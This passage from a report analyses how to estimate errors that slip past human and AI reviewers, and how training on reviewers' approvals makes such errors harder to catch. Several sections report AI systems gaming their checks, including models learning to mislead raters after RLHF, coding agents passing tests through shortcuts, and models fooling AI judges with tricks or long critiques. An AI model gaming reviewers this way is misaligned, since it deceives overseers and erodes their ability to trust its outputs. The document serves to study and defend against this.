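In the earlier batch of 10,000 accepted outputs, 1,000 were flagged, and 30% of the flagged outputs were wrong. If the flags came from a critique model, the lower bound on the error rate is 0.10 × 0.30, or 3%. Experts estimated that the other 9,000 outputs contained 180 errors, so the model caught 300 of 480 errors, a recall of 62.5%. Dividing 3% by 0.625 gives a full rate of 4.8%. Without a sample of unflagged outputs, recall would have to be measured another way, usually by planting errors. A recall of 90% on planted errors would give an estimate of 3.3%, and a recall of 30% would give 10%.

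The planted errors should resemble only the ones that reviewers missed, unlike in Mills's estimate. If a critique model catches 90% of obvious errors and 30% of subtle ones, and reviewers have already removed nearly all the obvious ones, the model's recall on accepted work will be close to 30%.

Even the lower bound depends on how accurately people check the flags. In the example, 700 of the 1,000 flags are false alarms. If people confirm all 300 real errors but also accept 30% of the false alarms, they will report 510 errors, or 5.1% of the batch, which is more than the true rate.

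### "Flawless" answers in ChatGPT's training data

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) applied this procedure to human ratings of ChatGPT's answers. They trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to point out problems in answers, and ran it on a large part of the ChatGPT training data that a human rater had called "flawless". Whenever CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique at hand. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that CriticGPT had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. Most of the answers were not code, although CriticGPT was trained mainly to criticize code.

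The 24% is a share of the "flawless" answers that CriticGPT flagged, not of all "flawless" answers, and McAleese and colleagues don't report how many it flagged. Reviewers would have confirmed problems in 2.4% of all "flawless" answers if CriticGPT flagged 10% of them, and in 12% if it flagged half.

In a separate replication, a second rater saw "flawless" answers without critiques and gave them similarly low ratings 6% of the time. The two groups of answers were different, so the results don't show that critiques made people four times as good at finding errors. Suppose CriticGPT flagged a quarter of the data, and that quarter contained every answer that a second rater would have marked down. Raters would then have marked down 24% of the flagged answers without reading any critiques.

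The confirmation rate also depends on how readily a model flags, so a high rate may only mean that the model flags very little. McAleese and colleagues used another model to predict how highly people would rate each critique. Reviewers were more likely to find a real problem in answers whose critiques scored high. Dropping low-scoring critiques therefore raises c but lowers f, and any real errors among the dropped flags go uncounted.

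### Do critiques reveal errors or persuade raters?

A critique can help someone see a real error, but it can also convince them that a sound answer is wrong. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) acknowledges that raters sometimes make mistakes after reading critiques that describe nonexistent problems. Reviewers of the "flawless" data did not confirm a substantial problem in 76% of the flagged answers, so they did not accept every critique. But they could still have been wrong about some of the 24% in which they did confirm one.

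Experiments with known errors provide better evidence. In 2022 OpenAI showed one group of raters eight model-written critiques of each summary they were checking, while another group got no help. Some summaries contained subtle flaws planted by their writers. Raters with critiques spotted 45% of these flaws, compared with 27% for raters without them, so the critiques revealed real errors. On summaries written by a model, raters with critiques found 50% more flaws, but that figure is harder to interpret because there was no list of planted flaws to check their findings against.

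Critiques didn't significantly help people identify correct solutions to difficult programming problems. McAleese and colleagues gave people two programs, one that passed its tests and one that failed, along with a critique of each. People had 20 minutes to pick the correct program and could not run the code. The researchers had generated a large number of programs to find correct ones, but only one critique per program. They suspect that the critic couldn't spot the bugs with so much less computation.

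Critiques may also make people's judgements more alike, but the evidence is weak. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people read the same AI critique of a research paper and then rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. Its original reviewers had rated it 3, 6, 6 and 8. With only four ratings in each group, the difference could easily be chance.

A better experiment would have people rate both flagged and unflagged answers, with and without critiques. Ratings of flagged answers without critiques would show how much of the 24% came from CriticGPT's choice of answers. Including false critiques of answers known to be correct would show how often people believe them. People should be less easily persuaded by a false claim when they can check it directly, for example by running a test that makes the program fail.

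### Bugs written to fool a critic

CriticGPT learned mostly from bugs that people had inserted. Contractors edited code written by ChatGPT to add a subtle bug, then described the bug as if they had found it in a code review. In one example, the edit replaced several separate lists with several references to the same list, so that changing one would change them all. The contractors then compared critiques of the altered code. They could easily tell whether a critique had caught the bug because they already knew what it was.

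To make the bugs harder to find, McAleese and colleagues gave the contractors a critique model and asked them to check that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. They also tested CriticGPT on natural bugs, which were ChatGPT mistakes that an earlier rater had noticed. The inserted bugs were more severe on average than the natural ones and harder for people to find.

Neither the natural bugs nor the inserted ones are a good sample of the errors in "flawless" work. People had already caught all the natural bugs, so these were probably easier to find than the ones people missed. The inserted bugs were harder to find, but they reflected what contractors thought to insert and what an earlier critic could miss. CriticGPT was also trained on inserted bugs, and one version learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among them. Its recall on inserted bugs would therefore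 overestimate its recall on a batch in which those types were common.

CriticGPT caught many more inserted bugs than experienced contractors did, even though the contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each example. But it also reported nonexistent or trivial problems much more often than they did. Critiques with more claims generally caught more bugs and contained more false alarms. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques produced fewer false alarms than the model alone. They often deleted its comments but less often added their own, so they probably didn't catch many of the bugs it missed.

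### How much recall and false alarms can vary

Measured recall can vary widely with the instructions and the errors. Zubeldia and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to review astrophysics papers with planted errors. It caught 2.4% of the mathematical errors when given a one-sentence prompt asking for a referee report, and 45.2% when given detailed instructions. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) tested the same model on 29 real errors in mathematics and computer science papers, and it caught 55.2%. Their tool, which uses the model to check each part of a paper at length, caught 89.7%.

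If people had confirmed ten errors, dividing by these four recalls would give totals from about 11 to more than 400. A company therefore has to measure recall on similar errors, with the same model and instructions it uses for the audit.

The 29 errors that Jayaram and colleagues used suit the formula better than most planted errors, because they survived until publication and later led to corrections or retractions. But someone eventually noticed all of them, and errors that nobody has noticed may be harder to find. The sample is also small, so the 95% interval for the tool's recall runs from about 74% to 96%.

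Automatically planted errors may be too easy to find, which would inflate recall. *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to insert 1,164 contradictions into copies of 257 AI papers. People who examined 50 of the contradictions judged that 34% did not fit coherently into the surrounding text, which could make them stand out. Scoring can also make recall look too low. A second language model decided whether a review had caught each contradiction, and in a test it recognized only 86.8% of the correct catches. At that rate, a measured recall of 52% would correspond to a true recall of 60%.

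False alarms vary just as much. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), three openly available models each reported "clear errors" in most of the articles they judged from eight journals, and one of them, Gemma 3 27B, did so in almost every article. A manual check found that some of the claims were wrong and others identified real but minor errors, such as a missing decimal point. The number of claims depended much more on the model than on the journal, so the rate at which a model reports errors is very weak evidence of how many errors the work contains unless the reports are confirmed.

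More careful systems do better. Zubeldia and colleagues ran 12 AI reviewers on papers without planted errors and found false-positive rates below 10% for most of them. Mathematical claims were the main source of false positives. The test counted only clear allegations of error, not vague or debatable comments. Authors who tried Google's tool before submitting papers to two conferences gave less favorable reports. Among survey respondents, 56% at one conference and 65% at the other found its feedback mostly or entirely factual.

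Running a model repeatedly finds more errors but also produces more claims to check. Jayaram and colleagues give the example of a model that lists ten possible problems per run and has a 10% chance of including a critical error. After ten runs, someone has to check about 100 claims to find one critical error. Repetition can't find errors the model never notices, and other models tend to miss many of the same ones.

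### Mistakes in published AI papers

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-5 to build a checker for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and tables that contradict the text. One copy of the model listed possible mistakes and another tried to remove the false alarms. The checker found an average of 4.66 alleged mistakes per paper in 2,500 papers that had passed peer review at two leading AI conferences and a journal. The study measured both its precision and its recall, so the results can be used in the whole calculation.

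The researchers then examined 316 of the alleged mistakes and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. To measure recall, they planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker caught 60%. The formula works for mistakes per paper as well as for shares of outputs:

| Step | Mistakes per paper |
|---|---|
| Alleged by the checker | 4.66 |
| Multiplied by 0.832 (lower bound) | 3.9 |
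| Divided by 0.60 (estimate) | 6.5 |

Recall ranged from 54% for wrong cross-references to 67% for mathematical mistakes. Using a separate recall for each type changes the estimate only slightly, to 6.3 mistakes per paper. The small sample of 90 planted mistakes matters more, because it is compatible with a recall of roughly 50% to 70%, which would give between 5.5 and 7.8 per paper.

These figures also assume that both tests represent the 2,500 papers. The 316 alleged mistakes came only from papers in which the checker had reported at least one potentially serious mistake, about 27% of the full set. Precision could differ in the rest. The planted mistakes may have been easier or harder to find than the ones that peer reviewers missed.

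Some false alarms had simple causes. In one case, the software that converted a paper to text dropped a square root sign, and the checker flagged the resulting formula as wrong. In another, the checker flagged an unusual but properly defined symbol. The people who confirmed mistakes could read the checker's reasoning, which might have influenced their judgment, but they also did their own checking. For one alleged flaw in a proof, a reviewer constructed a counterexample showing that the theorem itself was false.

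The checker reported at least one mistake in 99.2% of the papers. Since most of its claims were right, nearly every paper probably contained a mistake by this definition, but most mistakes were minor. People classified 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes as substantive, meaning they could affect the results or mislead a reader. The checker classified 76 as substantive, and only 62 were in both groups. An estimate of the share of papers with a serious mistake would therefore depend heavily on who judged severity.

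Bianchi and colleagues also found that the number of alleged mistakes per NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Longer papers don't fully explain this, because the number also rose when they checked only the first ten pages. But the trend in real mistakes could differ if the checker's precision or recall changed from year to year.

### Wrong labels in preference and medical data

Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, flagged responses without using written critiques. They audited top-rated responses in HelpSteer2, a public dataset for training AI systems, and flagged a response if showing it to a language model as an example made the model worse at predicting other top-rated responses. They then paired each flagged response with a similar low-rated one and asked another model whether both had the same flaw.

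The second model confirmed a contradiction in 18 of 70 flagged pairs (26%) and in 4 of 70 randomly chosen unflagged pairs (6%). These rates are close to CriticGPT's 24% and 6%, but the comparison is fairer because the same model judged both groups in the same way, so the difference comes from which pairs the method flagged.

The unflagged sample also makes it possible to estimate recall without planting errors. Four of the 70 sampled pairs were contradictions, which suggests about 145 among all 2,540 unflagged pairs. The method had flagged only 18 of about 163 contradictions, a recall of about 11%. The flagged pairs alone give a lower bound of 0.7% for the share of all pairs that are contradictions, and including the unflagged pairs raises the estimate to about 6%. Because the sample contained only four contradictions, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 14%.

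No person checked these verdicts. Song and colleagues also audited the test portion of another dataset, in which people had chosen the better of two responses. One model judged 191 labels there to be wrong. At least two of three models agreed on only 118 of these, and all three agreed on only 38.

*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) used physicians to check MedCalc-Bench, a dataset that tests whether AI systems can calculate medical scores from patient notes. GPT-4 had extracted the data behind the benchmark's official answers. An AI auditor flagged 279 of the 1,047 test answers (26.6%) as probably wrong. A physician reviewed seven of the flagged answers and agreed with the auditor on all seven, but had chosen them personally and could read the auditor's criticism.

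The researchers then had AI systems recalculate the answers without seeing the official ones. For at least 27.3% of the questions, the official answer disagreed with the new one or there was no valid answer. This is close to the auditor's 26.6%, but both steps used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could have made the same mistakes twice.

Physicians also calculated 50 of the disputed answers themselves, in most cases without seeing the official or new answer. They agreed with the official answer in 10 cases and with the new one in 37. This is good evidence that many official answers were wrong. But the 80% error rate among these 50 can't be applied to the other disputed answers, because the researchers had picked cases with especially large disagreements.

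### The same clinical notes under different standards

The confirmation rate depends on what the checkers count as an error, even when the outputs and flags are the same. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) studied three commercial AI products that listen to medical consultations and write clinical notes. The products wrote 565 notes from recordings or transcripts of 142 consultations, none with real patients. Some notes described a physical examination when the consultation was a telephone call. Another replaced ibuprofen, which the patient was taking, with a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned.

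An AI model searched every note 12 times and proposed 13,678 errors. It rated 5,898 of them important enough to check. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each one, and a third settled their disagreements. This left 618 proposed errors across 177 notes (31.3%).

No clinician had signed these notes, so the 31.3% is an estimate of how often the products make errors, not of how often errors remain after human review. A clinician would presumably correct some errors before signing, but Fox and colleagues did not measure how many.

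The models had strict instructions to reject a finding for any defensible reason. As a test of how much this mattered, one of the models rechecked 1,295 of the proposed errors, from 115 notes, under a lenient instruction to keep any finding that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, even a minor or arguable one.

| Checker | Instruction | Proposed errors confirmed | Notes with a confirmed error |
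|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model to settle disagreements | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Changing only the instruction raised the confirmation rate from 9.3% to 79.0%. Under the lenient standard, almost every note had something to correct. The difference was clearest for information under the wrong heading, where the strict panel confirmed 4.3% of findings and the lenient checker confirmed 88.5%. Both decisions are reasonable, since a misplaced fact is worth moving but may do no harm where it is. Choosing a standard before the audit, and using it to measure recall too, at least makes clear what the resulting rate means.

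The standard also affects which types of error appear common. The strict panel confirmed 32% of proposed errors in doses and other measured values but only 6% of proposed omissions. A wrong dose is easy to verify against the transcript, while deciding whether a note should have included a fact takes judgement. AI checkers also have trouble noticing omissions, such as the deletions that every system missed in Litvak's psychology papers. In a related test described by Fox and colleagues, the better of two specialized methods caught only 37% of notes with a missing fact. Using a single recall figure for all errors would therefore make omissions look rarer than they are.

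Two clinicians checked some of the panel's decisions without knowing what it had decided. They upheld 32 of 33 confirmed findings, which suggests that the panel raised few false alarms. But they also judged all 13 rejected findings they saw to be real errors. The panel may have been too strict, or the clinicians may have tended to accept any finding they were shown. Including some invented errors would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

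## What happens when outputs are optimized to pass review?

A language model's errors can become harder to see because reviewers missed earlier ones, whereas a radiologist who misses a tumour doesn't make the next one harder to see. This happens when developers train models on reviewers' approvals, or generate several drafts and keep the one that reviewers rate highest. Both practices remove the errors that reviewers notice and leave the ones they overlook.

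### How approval changes the mix of errors

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 outputs contain one error each and the rest contain none. Ninety of the errors are visible, meaning that each reviewer has an 80% chance of finding any one of them. The other ten are hidden, and that chance is 5%. Two reviewers work separately, and the developer accepts an output only if neither reports an error.

Both reviewers miss a visible error with probability 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, so about 3.6 of the 90 visible errors go undetected. They both miss a hidden error with probability 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, so about 9 of the 10 hidden errors go undetected. Hidden errors were 10% of errors before review, but they are 71% of the missed ones.

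If the developer trains a new model to imitate the accepted outputs, and the model copies them faithfully, its errors will have about the same mix as theirs, roughly 30 visible for every 70 hidden. This happens even if nobody intends it and the model isn't trying to deceive anyone. The filter that raised the share of wrong official answers in Humanity's Last Exam worked the same way.

In this case the new model is better than the old one, since only about 1.4% of its outputs contain an error, or 100 errors in about 7,200 outputs. On harder tasks, the same selection can make hidden errors more common. Suppose 10% of a model's outputs are correct, 81% have a visible error and 9% have a hidden one. Of the outputs that reviewers accept, 47% are correct, 15% have a visible error and 38% have a hidden one. A model that imitated the accepted outputs would be correct far more often than the original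 model, but it would also make about four times as many hidden errors.

RLHF adjusts a model gradually instead of filtering its outputs once. It can also lead the model to make new kinds of hidden error, while a filter can only let through errors the model already makes.

### What happens to the overlap estimate

The table shows what the same two reviewers would find, on average, in two batches that each contain 100 errors, one from before training and one from after.

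| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Visible errors | 90 | 30 |
| Hidden errors | 10 | 70 |
| Found by each reviewer | 72.5 | 27.5 |
| Found by both | 57.6 | 19.4 |
| Found by at least one | 87.4 | 35.6 |
| Total estimated from the overlap | 91 | 39 |
| Predicted missed | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Actually missed | 12.6 | 64.4 |

The estimate changes little because nearly all the errors that both reviewers find are visible. After training, each reviewer still finds 70% of the errors on the other's list, down from 79%, so both look thorough even though their true recall has dropped from 72.5% to 27.5%. In the covariance formula, this means training has made the errors more unequal in difficulty.

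If both batches have 1,000 outputs, the residual error rate rises from 1.4% before training to 6.7% after, while the rate estimated from the overlap falls from 0.42% to 0.35%. If the trained model's 100 errors are spread over 7,200 outputs instead, its residual error rate is about 0.9%, but the estimate is 0.05%. With either batch size, the reviewers miss about 19 times as many of the trained model's errors as the formula predicts, compared with about three times as many before training.

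### What happens to the other estimates

Mills's estimate assumes that reviewers find planted errors as often as real ones. Suppose 90% of the planted errors are visible and 10% are hidden, the same mix as the real errors before training. The two reviewers together catch 87% of the planted errors and find 87.4 real ones, so the estimated total is 100. After training, they still catch 87% of the planted errors but find only 35.6 real ones, so the estimated total is 41, with 5 missed. Recall on planted errors stays the same because training has changed only the real errors, so it can't be used to detect the problem. The estimate is a lower bound on average only if planted errors are at least as easy to find as real ones.

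A discovery curve assumes that the remaining errors are about as easy to find as the ones already found. After training, the first review finds 27.5 errors and the second adds 8.1. If the reviews count as two equal periods of effort, the exponential curve gives a total of 39. This matches the overlap formula, because the two formulas are algebraically the same for two equally good reviewers. Further reviews would reveal a problem, since reviewers would find 3.2 new errors in a fourth review and the curve predicts only 0.7. But errors that nobody can see would never appear in the data.

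Discovery curves also become unreliable if a developer retrains the model during the review. With weekly updates, reviewers may find fewer errors each week because the model makes fewer visible ones. Someone who fits a curve to these counts will mistake the decline for a fixed set of errors running out.

Having experts re-grade a random sample doesn't depend on the first reviewers, so the reviewers' weaknesses don't bias the estimate as long as the experts don't share them. Suppose the experts recognize 95% of visible errors and 40% of hidden ones. Re-grading would then give an estimate of about 7 missed errors before training, when the true number was 12.6, and about 26 after training, when it was 64.4. Both estimates are too low, but they rise with the true number. If the experts raise no false alarms, the estimate is a lower bound on average.

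The accuracy of an estimate from a critique model depends on whether developers also used the model in training. Suppose the model correctly flags half of all missed errors, visible or hidden, and people confirm its flags correctly. Dividing the confirmed errors by 0.5 gives the right total for both batches. But if the model's verdicts were part of the reward, the surviving hidden errors would mostly be ones it misses too. If its recall on them is 5%, people will confirm about 3.8 errors, and dividing by the old recall of 0.5 gives 7.5 instead of 64.4.

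| Method | Estimated missed before training | Estimated missed after training |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between two reviewers | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Discovery curve from two reviews | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Planted errors with the old mix | 12.6 | 5.1 |
| Re-grading by experts | 7.0 | 26.4 |
| Critique model not used in training | 12.6 | 64.4 |
| Critique model used in training | 12.6 | 7.5 |
| True number | 12.6 | 64.4 |

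### When an estimate is not a lower bound

An estimate for optimized outputs isn't necessarily a lower bound, because other problems can push it up. Suppose each reviewer of the trained batch also raises 30 false alarms, all different, and nobody checks them. Each list then has 57.5 entries, still with 19.4 in common, and the formula gives 75 missed errors when there are 64. False alarms matter more after training because reviewers find fewer real errors, so false alarms make up a larger share of each list.

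Planting harder errors can overcorrect and make the estimate too high. If all the planted errors are hidden ones, the two reviewers will catch about 10% of them. The 35.6 real errors they find will then give an estimated total of 365 instead of 100.

The overlap estimate can also be too high when reviewers divide the work. If they split the 30 visible errors, as in the earlier example of figures and text, they will have only about 3 errors in common, so the formula estimates 85 missed errors when there are 66.

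A stricter check can also raise false alarms. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes a set of programming problems whose original tests accepted 15.3% of the sampled programs that a longer set of tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of those accepted programs were wrong, so counting every disagreement as a missed error would have roughly doubled the estimate.

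In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) gave AI coding agents problems along with some of the tests, and held out the rest. An agent could revise its program until it passed the visible tests, which is a form of optimization without any training. The held-out tests made mistakes in both directions. In three cases, Anthropic's Claude Code used a shortcut that passed both sets of tests without solving the problem in general. The held-out tests also rejected a few honest attempts. Some of these were wrong because they missed an unusual case, but others were correct but slow, so rejecting them may have been a mistake.

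Gabor and colleagues reviewed every submission that an automatic method had flagged and only spot-checked the rest, so their count of cheating is a lower bound if the reviewers judged the flagged cases correctly. Any estimate described as a lower bound needs a similar argument that false reports are rare and that the errors used to measure recall are no harder to find than the real ones.

### People reviewing answers before and after RLHF

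The experiment by Wen and colleagues that opened the discussion of missed errors tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder for people to catch. It used two small language models, one that answered questions about long passages and one that wrote programs. For the questions, the researchers tried a reward model based on people's judgements of similar arguments and a general one based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare AI answers. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. These rewards matched reviewers' verdicts almost as well as the reviewers agreed with each other.

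Thirty-five people then reviewed the answers to the questions. Ten students reviewed the programs, spending up to ten minutes on each, and could run them on their own tests. The reviewers didn't know whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward based on similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
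| Questions, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The paper's headline increases of 24.1% and 18.3% come from the first and last rows and are percentage-point differences. On the questions in the first row, recall fell from 59% to 35%, which is worse than guessing. Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 points across the three experiments, while correctness barely improved.

Reviewers used their full three minutes on the questions both times and spent slightly longer on the programs after RLHF, so they had not become careless. The questions were also the same, because the comparison covers only those that both versions of the model got wrong.

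Training changed the outputs. Reviewers often looked for code that would fail on extreme inputs, and the trained model wrote less of it. It also wrote programs that were harder to read, so reviewers relied more on their own tests. One wrong program passed every test its reviewer wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. When answering questions, the trained model made up more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often.

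### A challenge to the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that flaws in the training setup caused much of this effect. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but the training code cut them off after fewer than 500. In their check, GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models weren't given the passages at all, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it.

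Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment that used the general reward. They switched to a newer model, gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model, and made some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they shortened the passages again, accuracy remained close to chance. The programming experiment had a milder version of the same flaw, with about a third of the problem descriptions cut short.

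*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a response from the original team. They pointed out that common training software also shortens inputs, and said they had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document. Some reviewers do work that way, but the original paper presented its setup as standard practice and did not mention the shortened inputs or the withheld passage.

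The original result is therefore good evidence of what can happen when rewards barely depend on whether an answer is right, but it doesn't reliably show how large the effect is in ordinary RLHF. A control experiment by Wen and colleagues supports this reading. When they rewarded the models based on whether their answers were actually correct, correctness improved and approval of wrong outputs rose much less.

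Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human reviews, so their result doesn't show whether the remaining wrong answers had become harder to catch. Suppose reviewers' approval rate for wrong answers had still risen from 46.7% to 70.2% while accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. Out of 100 answers, reviewers would have approved 20 wrong ones instead of 24, but an estimate based on their earlier recall would have been only 13.

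*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern with a different measure. After RLHF, the share of a model's responses that received the top satisfaction rating rose sharply to more than 80%, but misleading language also became more common. On political questions, vague "weasel words" increased by 9.8%. Misleading language isn't always an error, so this is only indirect evidence about the residual error rate.

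### Why the training record can't reveal the errors

Wen and colleagues could measure the change because they knew the right answers. A developer who has only a checker's verdicts may be unable to detect it. Moya and colleagues prove that the training record can be the same whether or not some accepted responses are wrong. This holds even if the record includes every prompt, response and model update, as long as the checker's verdict on a given response never changes.

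In the proof, training starts from the same model and uses the same random choices in both cases. The model therefore gives the same first response, and the checker returns the same verdict, because the verdict depends on the response and not on the truth. The same verdict leads to the same update and the same next response, and this repeats at every later step.

Knowing that some accepted responses are wrong doesn't tell us which ones. If every correct response the checker accepts were wrong instead, and vice versa, the record would be the same, so any guess about a particular response would be right in one case and wrong in the other. No change to training is guaranteed to help either, because any change that makes wrong accepted responses rarer in one case makes correct ones rarer in the other.

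The proof assumes that the checker accepts every correct response, but allowing it to reject some doesn't help, because that only adds to the possible explanations of the record. The same reasoning extends to several reviewers if their verdicts depend only on the output, because those verdicts would be the same whether the outputs they all accept are right or wrong. An overlap estimate can still be accurate, but only if its assumptions about the errors are true.

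The result rules out a guarantee, but an alarm may still work on a particular task. Audits of accepted responses can provide some of the missing evidence.

Moya and colleagues also work out when accepted errors become more common relative to correct responses. In their simplest example, a model chooses among three responses to one prompt. It gives the correct one with probability G, a wrong one that the checker accepts with probability H, and one that the checker rejects with probability N. Under an idealized form of training, the logarithm of H/G changes at the rate

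N(H − G).

If the wrong response that the checker accepts is more common than the correct one, training widens the gap between them. The checker rewards both equally, so training reinforces whichever the model already gives more often. Real models are more complicated, because learning to give one response also changes the probability of others.

The researchers tested this on a small language model, which had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that was wrong except for those two. After 20 rounds of training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the responses to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. This shows that approval and correctness can differ widely, but the researchers made the checker easy to fool, so the result doesn't indicate how large the gap usually is.

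### Do better reviewers undo the effect?

Better reviewers help, at least at first. In the worked example, suppose new reviewers each find half of the hidden errors instead of 5%. The overlap formula would then predict 14 missed errors for the trained batch, close to the true figure of 19. But if the developer trains the next model on the new reviewers' approvals, the surviving errors will increasingly be ones that these reviewers also miss.

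Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared weak and strong AI checkers. They trained a model to answer medical and science questions, and a checker rewarded it for each listed criterion its answer met. Three stronger models re-checked the answers. At regular intervals, the researchers counted the criteria that the checker had newly credited but all three stronger models rejected.

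| Checker used in training | Medical answers | Science answers |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker (GPT-4o-mini) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Stronger (GPT-OSS-120B) | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The stronger checker stopped the share of wrong credits from growing but did not eliminate them. Mahmoud and colleagues call these rates lower bounds because they count a credit as wrong only if all three models reject it. The rates are lower bounds if the three models rarely make the same mistake, but language models often do. The three models agreed with human graders only about as well as human graders agree with each other.

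The kinds of mistake the weaker checker made hardly changed during training. The most common was crediting an answer that met only part of a criterion, such as one that gave only one of two required facts. The checker's credits became less reliable as the model produced more answers of a kind that the checker already misjudged.

Even a reviewer who applies a list of criteria carefully can miss errors that the criteria don't cover. With the stronger checker, judges who used the criteria preferred the trained model's answers, while judges who ignored them preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise.

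Another approach is to give the reviewer an opponent's criticism. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a weaker, fixed AI judge as the reward. Without criticism, the judge's approvals rose while the model's accuracy fell, and the judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. When the model also learned to criticize its own solutions before the judge decided, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with criticism, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the reward was based on the correct answers. Some of the added stability could come from slower training, since the learning rate was a quarter as high in the runs with criticism.

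In early experiments, the critic also learned to exploit the judge by writing long critiques, which persuaded the judge, and it soon won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues prevented this by limiting critiques to 150 words, which also left less room for valid objections. The judge was a language model and the problems had answers that a program could check, so the benefit for human reviewers of less clear-cut work is uncertain.

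Fixing a reviewer's known weaknesses helps for a while. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which models learned to fool an AI judge with certain words or symbols. Retraining the judge on examples of these tricks cut the average number of wrong approvals during training from 655 to 42. A new search still found tricks that worked on the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time.

Training makes only some weaknesses in review worse. In one experiment in the survey, a model trained with a checker that accepted any answer containing the word "python" reached 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with an accurate checker. When a similar trick worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to use it. In another study, inadequate software tests accepted some wrong programs, but these did not become more common over 800 training steps. Random mistakes by a checker mostly slowed learning.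 A reviewer who misses one wrong figure in five because of tiredness therefore gives a model much less to exploit than one who never checks figures.

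## Which checks still work when errors are hidden from reviewers?

A check can reveal hidden errors in optimized outputs if it uses information that did not influence those outputs and does not depend on what the original reviewers can see. In the earlier example of a trained model with 64 missed errors, the critique model that developers had used in training gave an estimate of about 7, because it had influenced the outputs. A new reviewer with the same abilities as the original two would not have influenced the outputs, but would find only about 4 of the 64 errors.

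Four checks can still reveal errors hidden from reviewers: random audits by stronger judges, later outcomes, tests withheld from the model, and formal proofs. Each covers only some errors.

### Audits that stay out of training

In the same example, experts who recognized 40% of hidden errors would have estimated 26 missed errors. This is too low, but much closer to the true number than the estimates from the reviewers' own lists.

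Suppose the developer then uses the experts' verdicts as feedback, and only the errors that the experts approved remain, about 38 of the 64. How many of these the experts find in the next audit depends on why they missed them. If they were short of time and have a 40% chance of recognizing each hidden error, they will find about 15. If there are kinds of error that they never recognize, the remaining errors will all be of those kinds, and the audit will give an error rate of zero despite the 38 errors.

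Training a model on half of the verdicts and measuring it on the other half prevents it from memorizing the audited answers, but both halves still come from experts with the same blind spots. The developer needs different judges to measure the result, preferably ones who use a different method.

Audits can lose value even when nobody trains on them. Suppose a developer audits 400 outputs from each of ten versions of a model and releases the version with the fewest errors. If all ten have a true error rate of 3%, the best sample will contain about 7 errors on average instead of 12, so the released version will appear to have an error rate of about 1.8%. Auditing a new sample from the chosen version corrects this.

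Signals from inside a model can help auditors decide which outputs to sample most heavily. Gulati and Wunder trained a small classifier, called a probe, that used a language model's internal activity while it judged an answer to predict whether the answer was wrong. In tests with three models on two mathematics benchmarks, the probe caught 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points more of the errors than the model's own verdict did when each method selected 5% of answers for review.

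The probe became less accurate whenever Gulati and Wunder applied it to the other benchmark, so they recommend revalidating it after any change to the model, the data or the way the model runs. The probe may also detect the model's uncertainty rather than its errors, in which case it would miss wrong answers for which that uncertainty is low. A random sample of the answers that the probe classifies as safe is therefore still necessary.

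### Using audits to correct training

A developer may decide that using audits to fix a model matters more than keeping them as an independent measure of its errors. Moya and colleagues proved that training records alone can't reveal errors that reviewers accepted, and they also designed a way to use audits during training.

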